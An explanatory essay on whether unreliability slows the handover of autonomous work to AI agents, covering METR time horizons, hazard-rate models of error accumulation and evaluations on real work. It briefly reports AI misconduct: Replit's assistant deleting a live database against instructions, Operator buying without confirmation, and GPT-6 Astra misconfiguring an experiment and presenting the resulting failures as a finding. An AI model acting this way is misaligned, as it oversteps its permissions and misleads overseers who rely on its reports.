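# Unreliability, abandoned projects and the autonomy of AI agents

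## Why unreliability might hold back autonomous agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's order system to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent can look up an order and issue a refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain how refunds work. People decide how much an agent may do without supervision, and they face pressure in both directions. Competition favours firms that give agents more autonomy, but botched tasks, abandoned projects and agents that their owners had to withdraw from service are reasons to keep a person in charge. It is unclear whether such failures will only delay the handover of work to agents or permanently prevent part of it.

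### The agent loop

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The software around the model sends it this request and a description of the available tools. The model requests a test run, and the software runs the tests and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests and receives the contents of the file and its tests. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. Finally it writes a short message reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that message contains no tool request.

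*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and notes that the main product is often the changed files rather than the closing message. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the work is right. In Anthropic's example, tests check the work before the loop ends. Without them, a confident message about a broken file would also have ended the loop. Each result also feeds into the next choice, so a misreading on the second pass can affect the edit on the third. And because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary when a session grows long, which can lose instructions from the start of the conversation.

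People can step in just before the software carries out a model's request. A Claude Code user can approve some tools in advance, block others and require the software to ask before using the rest. If the user refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do. Benchmarks usually express it as a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task correctly. Reliability is how dependably it performs, and a success rate can hide a lot of that. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four components from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

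- consistency: the agent repeats its successes when it runs the same task again;
- robustness: it copes with small changes, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription";
- predictability: its stated confidence tells users when it is likely to fail;
- safety, in a narrow sense: when it does fail, the harm stays small.

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half, while the second has a 50% chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A firm could give the first agent only the tasks it always completes, but the second agent has no such tasks.

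Autonomy differs from both because people grant it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision about how far an agent operates without its user. They describe five roles for the user, from an operator who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who only monitors. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

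Autonomy has three parts: how long an agent runs without human review, how consequential its permitted actions are, and how few of those actions need approval. Feng and colleagues would treat what an agent can do with its tools separately, as "agency", and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on regulated industries, does the same. The distinction has some merit, but a firm deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised has to weigh what the agent can do together with how freely it can act.

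An agent can score high on one part and low on another. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude rate a large sample of agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for independence from human instruction. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for independence and 1.7 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. (Some of the actions may have been simulations; Anthropic could not tell.)

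Delegation means handing a task to an agent. Delegation is checked if somebody reviews the result before it takes effect, and unchecked otherwise.

### The argument from competition

The case for expecting more autonomy grew out of an older debate about "tool" AI. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do with it. An agent would score the routes in the same way and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could remain a tool, and would be far safer that way.

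Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that an AI built as a tool would not remain one, partly because people are slow. If human oversight takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. Removing the overseer saves a larger share of the time as models get faster. If a model works for nine minutes and a person reviews the result for one, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If a faster model needs only one minute, dropping the same review saves half.

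People in the loop can also add errors. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. The human contributed less as the programs improved, and from around 2007 human slips, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Besides, customers mostly want the outcome rather than advice, just as people who ask for directions want to reach their destination.

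Gwern's other reason is that a system learns more when it chooses which data to look at and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting moves from human games, but it went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

Gwern also offers a very short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. However, the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when not to act. An agent that deletes files it should have left alone does not meet this condition. The proof therefore covers only agents that already know when to hold back, and it is unclear whether unreliable agents do.

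The learning argument also seems weaker for a firm deciding how to use an agent it has bought. A developer can let a model practise in a simulated environment, and the firm can still require a person to approve each step in the real one. This keeps most of the benefit of learning by acting, but the agent works more slowly and the firm has to pay the person's wages.

The commercial part of the argument has held up well. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives business sense and user demand as the reasons developers are trying to make their AI systems agentic. Gwern expects agents to win "unless they're considerably worse". He also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

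### How failure could slow autonomy

The counter-argument goes through those exits. It is a chain of causes:

1. Agents fail at some of the tasks people give them.
2. The failures cost money or trust.
3. Whoever is responsible withholds permission, or ends the project.
4. Autonomy grows more slowly than the agents' abilities alone would have allowed.

A cancellation ends an agent project, before or after the agent enters regular use. A rollback cuts back an agent already in use by withdrawing it, narrowing its permissions, or bringing back human staff or approval.

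The first two links are easy to illustrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither incident shows on its own that anybody then gave agents less freedom, and the later links in the argument are more open to doubt. A failure that an automatic test catches may waste only a few minutes of computing. A customer may bear the loss, while the firm that sets the agent's permissions changes nothing. A firm that is harmed may add a safeguard and leave the agent's freedom much as it was. Firms may also cancel projects for lack of money or demand, so a count of cancellations is hard to interpret without knowing the reasons. And if a cautious firm loses business to a bolder one, autonomy still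 grows at the bolder firm.

Both arguments can apply to the same case. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm that lost heavily when its automated trading went wrong. A firm in that business could not stay profitable with many people in the loop, but having so few also made it hard to find the problem before the losses mounted.

Failures may also limit agents' autonomy without much reducing the number of agents in use. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish automation, where the agent decides, from augmentation, where it helps a person decide. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name is only annoying, because someone reads the suggestion, but highly variable output from an agent running an industrial plant is unacceptable. On this view, a firm could use agents everywhere and still let very few of them act unchecked.

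### Temporary delay or lasting limit

If the chain does hold, it might only delay delegation, which would still expand as agents improve, but later than their capabilities would suggest. It could also set a lasting limit, with people continuing to withhold some tasks from agents even as they keep improving.

A delay and a lasting limit look alike at any one moment, because in both cases people withhold some autonomy from agents. Anthropic's finding that users give its coding agent less latitude than it could handle fits either. Distinguishing them requires observing the same kind of task over several years. The evidence would favor a delay if firms that had refused to leave a task unchecked began to do so once agents became more reliable at it, or if firms that had cut an agent's permissions later restored them. It would favor a limit if human approvals stayed in place even though agents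 kept getting more reliable at the task and rivals all had access to them. Even then, unreliability might not be the cause, since a law might require a human signature however reliable agents became.

Whether unreliability holds back autonomous agents may vary by task, and it also depends on how hard the last few errors are to remove. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that high-stakes, unsupervised work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They acknowledge that a linear projection of their own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they don't believe progress will be linear.

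The equal-steps assumption suggests that unreliability will delay autonomous agents rather than limit them permanently. If each step takes about the same effort and developers keep making that effort, agents will eventually pass any fixed threshold short of perfection. A lasting limit would require another condition, such as steps that keep getting harder or a threshold that rises because people attempt riskier work.

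### The time horizon

All of this requires a way to measure how much agents have improved. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated level, such as 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They had skilled professionals and AI agents attempt a common set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long the successful humans took. For each agent they then fitted a curve of success against task length. In its simplest form the curve is

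P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. One task in the set was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. It took people 56 minutes, so the model's predicted chance of success on a task of this length is slightly below 50%. Horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, or about ten minutes for this model.

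An agent's 50% time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate also doesn't apply to each task individually. On tasks close to its horizon, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR measures difficulty in time even though a hard problem can be quick for an expert. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein explained that the measure is meant to set expertise aside and capture something like the number of actions a task requires.

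Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with a test set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports continued exponential gains in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

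The main problem for delegation is that the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. One of the original paper's main authors warns in a note for METR (2026) that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. According to the same note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. An agent could therefore become reliable enough for such work some time before anyone could show it.

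## How errors add up over a long task

A 50% time horizon is one point on a curve. A firm that wants to leave an agent unchecked needs to know the curve near 99%, where METR has too few tasks to measure it directly, so the firm has to extrapolate. The result depends on how an agent's errors accumulate during a task. Researchers have proposed several curves that fit the same data but differ widely at 99%.

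### Independent steps

The simplest model divides a task into *n* steps and gives the agent the same probability *p* of getting each one right. The chance that every step goes right is then

P(success) = *p*^*n*

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. The chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at step 69.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete, although people usually cite it as a reason for pessimism about long tasks. The number of steps at which success falls to a level *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and about 690 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point on a test of single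 steps and looks like stagnation there, but it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error at one step does not affect the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The last assumption is the least realistic, since a coding agent can make an error, see a test fail, fix the error and still succeed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore treat *p*^*n* as only a baseline, and use a simple probability model with invented numbers to show the effect of recovery. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive, even though a clean run still has a 3% chance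 of picking up an error at each step.

### A constant hazard rate

Real tasks do not come in equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that it stays the same throughout, with time measured by how long the work would take a person. This gives

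S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T50)

where S(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t* and T50 is the 50% time horizon. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether someone describes an hour of work as one task or as six tasks of ten minutes.

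Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six models. It fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, and has one parameter instead of two. Ord compared the fits by eye and asked for a formal comparison. On this curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which the agent has to get right, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

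Human success rates did not follow the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 0.4%. Ord mistakenly gives 6.25%, so people beat the prediction by much more than Ord thought. They may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from pooling people of different abilities, because the less able tend to fail earlier, leaving mostly the more able among those still succeeding. Ord noted in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

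### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which is standard in studies of survival and lets the hazard change over time:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/T50)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rises as the task goes on if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter every time the elapsed time doubles.

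Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no trend with model size. Hamilton read the values below 1 as good news for long tasks, since agents that get through the early part would become less likely to fail. The results persuaded Ord, who wrote in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. On tasks beyond their 50% horizon, they do better than the half-life model predicts, and on shorter tasks they do worse.

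Worse performance on shorter tasks matters more for delegation. This table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The slope of 0.8 and the *k* of 0.6 are illustrative and do not describe any particular agent.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 minutes | 25% |
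| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |

The three curves are built to agree at 50%. They differ by up to about a factor of two at 80% and by a factor of 17 at 99%. The 99% horizon is minutes or less on all three, so a firm that needs that level of reliability would get very little unchecked work out of a "10-hour" agent.

METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. Hamilton estimated that a test would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart on very easy tasks, where failures are rare.

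The 99% horizon depends on the curve's parameters as well as its type. A log-logistic slope of 1 instead of 0.8 would raise the 99% horizon in the example from 1.9 minutes to 6.1. Ord reports that the Weibull fit to METR's data gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic fit does, compared with about one-quarter in the example, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered even the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

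### What one curve cannot show

Hamilton and Ord used METR's curve, which shows success rates falling as tasks get longer, to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task. But METR did not observe how that risk changes. The points on its curve come from different tasks, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 100 hours on easy ones, with a constant hazard within each task. It completes 50% of one-hour hard tasks and 99% of one-hour easy tasks, or 75% on average. At ten hours, it completes almost none of the hard tasks but 93% of the easy ones, for an average of 47%. A single constant hazard that gave 75% at one hour would give only about 5% at ten. The averages therefore make the hazard appear to fall as a task goes on, even though it stays constant within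 each task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task *k* of at least β. The slope of 0.8 in the example could therefore come from a hazard that falls within each task (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 2). Similarly, a Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the within-task *k* is at least 0.6. Zhao also simulated an agent whose hazard was constant within each task (*k* = 1), on tasks of varying difficulty, and the fitted value was 0.53.

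So the fits do not support the claim that agents get safer as they go. They can still describe how often an agent succeeds on a mixed set of tasks, which is all the 10-hour example requires.

Running the agent twice on the same task supplies some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, the risk that builds up over a task is its difficulty multiplied by *t*^*k*. Two independent runs carry twice the risk of one. A single run carries that much risk if the task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long, so

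P(both runs succeed at length *t*) = S(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

Succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long if *k* is 1, or 1.4 times as long if *k* is 2. The agent with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 would succeed in both runs at a 10-hour task 33% of the time if *k* were 0.8, 36% if it were 1 and 43% if it were 2. More agreement between runs suggests a higher *k*, because differences between tasks then account for more of the curve's shape.

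METR has released two sets of results, Time Horizon 1.0 and the larger Time Horizon 1.1. They contain 170 and 228 tasks, but share 155 of them, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Zhao found no model in either release whose 95% interval pointed clearly to a falling hazard. This is a failure to find one, rather than proof that there is none. For frontier models, which Zhao defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals pointed clearly to a rising hazard:

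| Runs and tasks compared | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Zhao compared runs from different batches because runs that start together can share a fault in the surrounding software. They would agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which inflates *k*. With GPT-5, these pairs gave a *k* of about 3.3 in the first release and 2.2 in the second.

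The result for the second release is much weaker because it depends on how METR got the human times. Across all models, the median *k* was about 1.3 on tasks that METR had timed people doing and about 1.0 on tasks where it had estimated the time. For all tasks together it was 1.5, higher than for either group, so some of the apparent rise may come from combining the two, although the figure for estimated times covers fewer models.

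Zhao's method also relies on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Different runs of a task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must not change with task length, and the curve across tasks must be log-logistic. METR's choice of which tasks to repeat must also not have distorted the mix. Zhao's check for faults shared within a batch was weak. In simulations, it detected a modest level of shared faults at most 13% of the time. The intervals also don't account for how many models and subsets Zhao tested.

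Finally, *k* describes how risk changes during a task only if a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR tested each task at only one length, so nobody can check this assumption with its data. If it is false, a high *k* could instead mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. Repeated runs on shorter and longer versions of the same task would be a better test.

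### Longer or harder

Another possible explanation, which Hilton suggests in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, is that longer tasks have more parts and are therefore more likely to contain a very hard one. Agents would then fail mainly because of the hardest part, and less because small errors accumulate.

In Hilton's model, a task draws *a* random numbers and the AI model draws *b* from the same distribution. The AI model succeeds if it draws the highest number. Each of the *a* + *b* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* grows in proportion to the task's length, the result is exactly METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Hilton checked METR's fits and found slopes mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01 and people at 0.56. If the time people take is a noisy measure of *a*, the slopes should be a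 little under 1, because noise flattens the curve.

The model predicts the shape of METR's curve without assuming that errors build up, which counts in its favour. However, Hilton acknowledges that it ignores failures on the easier parts of a task, just as a constant hazard ignores recovery. Ord replied that he found it more natural to model an agent as facing the parts one by one, each with its own probability of success. His original model would be the special case in which all the probabilities are equal, and at the other extreme, success would depend only on the hardest part.

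The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If small errors accumulate, the agent needs to make fewer of them or catch more of them. If one hard part is the obstacle, more care on the rest of the task will change little, and the firm needs a more capable agent or a person who can do that part.

### Watching errors within a task

Some experiments separate the effects of length and difficulty by following an agent step by step. Sinha and colleagues used a task that never gets harder. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It does not need to plan or know anything else, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B,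 made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, whereas *p*^*n* assumes it stays constant. The cause could be the growing length of the text or the mistakes already in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length does some harm, but very large models stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the record made all of these models less accurate, and adding more lowered their accuracy further. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

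Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This suggests that the snowballing came from how developers trained and used certain models, and that better training can remove it, which is evidence that unreliability will delay autonomous agents rather than limit them permanently. But the task made it easy to escape past errors. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas an agent halfway through a software project has to build on its earlier work, including the mistakes.

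Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models would be more than 99.9% accurate at each step, yet GPT-5 completed about five times as many additions.

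Errors can become more frequent in one part of a long task while other parts stay reliable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 models process records over hundreds of steps while keeping a counter and recognising records that had come up before. Processing stayed roughly stable and the models made no errors in the counter, but they made more errors in recognising repeats as the run went on. They were no worse at recognising a record from a fixed number of steps back. The errors rose because longer runs required them to look further back, and because they mistook more new records for old ones. So whether the chance of error at each step rises may depend on how much of the work relies on information from much earlier in the run.

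In more realistic work, errors also seem to come in clusters. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which keeps difficulty constant. Successful runs tend to share a set of tool calls. After a call outside this set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, more than double the usual rate. Lee could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones in the first half of the run. Lee concludes that each departure from the shared set causes the next. However, some departures may be harmless alternatives, and a single misunderstanding in the middle of a run could produce a series of them.

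Wang and colleagues describe how one early error can spoil an entire run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The task got no harder and the agent made no new kind of mistake, but it never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

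They then had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and mark the first error that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended, and in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents sometimes responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error.

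The study leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its mistake in time, so it probably makes agents look worse at recovery than they are. No one has yet checked Claude's labels systematically, although they were within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the 88 runs. The early errors do not show that risk falls later. Agents tend to plan at the start, and if a run contains several errors, the first is likely to come early even if errors occur at a constant rate.

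### Human time and agent steps

In the largest of these experiments, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 ordinary tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% for 5 to 30 minutes, 51% for 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% for longer tasks.

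Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours. They treat the longer tasks as four times as long, so they predict 33% (0.76^4). But even the shortest task in the longer group takes a person six times as long as the longest in the shorter group. A factor of six gives 19%, and most pairs of tasks differ by far more. Measured in human time, success therefore fell more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, though by Zhao's argument the slow decline could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

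Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models had the most "meltdowns", which they describe as a collapse into loops and contradictions. DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. However, their detector measures variety in the agent's recent tool calls, and it takes roughly four different tools within five calls to trigger it. An agent stuck in a loop would tend to use fewer tools, so the detector may be picking up busy agents rather than confused ones.

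The comparison between kinds of work is more informative. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task that the agent completed correctly. Between the shortest and longest tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The number of steps helps explain the difference. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25.

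None of the ten models was a leading proprietary one, so their completion levels are weak evidence of how well the best agents perform. The gap between kinds of work still makes it hard to set one time limit for all unchecked tasks. On average, these agents completed a larger share of a document job that takes a person more than two hours than of a programming job that takes 5 to 30 minutes.

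## What tests show about success and consistency

The open-weight models that Khanal and colleagues tested were well behind the best models. Leading agents now complete far longer tasks, at least when a program can check the result, but they do much worse on the everyday work of the organisations that have tried them. An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at it again tomorrow, which a firm needs to know before it stops reviewing the agent's work.

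### Longer tasks

METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January 2026 to include 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. By March, Cotra described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that few tasks were left to distinguish them. For METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer.

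Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The figure presumably refers to the usual 50% success rate. Faisal also reports that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. In January, when the longest measured task length was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The length Faisal reports is therefore near the top of Cotra's forecast range.

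How fast time horizons are growing is better established than how long they are. METR treats its human completion times as exact, even where few people tried a task or somebody had to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all wrong in one direction, by as much as individual testers differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Stronger testers may also have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. That bias could affect the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check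 for it.

METR's new set also includes tasks that call for judgement, and agents do less well on them. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's staff.

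Training probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of task. Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A computer can score work in coding and mathematics, but nobody can tell as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. Humans may therefore keep doing work with slow or disputed feedback for longer, and it may be hard to notice when agents have become good enough to take it over. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

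### Success at real work

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tests agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. An agent has to gather the context and use tools as an employee would, and graders apply the standards they expect of human work. In October the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

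A score of 65% reflects the rubric items an agent met, not the share of tasks it completed. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the agents' submissions if they had come from a person, so the October success rate was zero by the standard that matters for delegating work without checking it. The rubric items that agents met may also have been the easier ones. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

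Some of the failures would have been hard to spot from the finished work. While evaluating other models in one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models and had little reason to suspect the setup.

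Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. As the delay view predicts, people handed over part of the job once an agent reached the standard. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the work.

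Early results on freelance work were far lower. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article gives scores from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Of the failures, 46% were below professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures are a starting point and only weak evidence about current agents.

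OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at tasks the company's own researchers give them. An AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded and estimates how long each task would have taken a person. The analysis excludes uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

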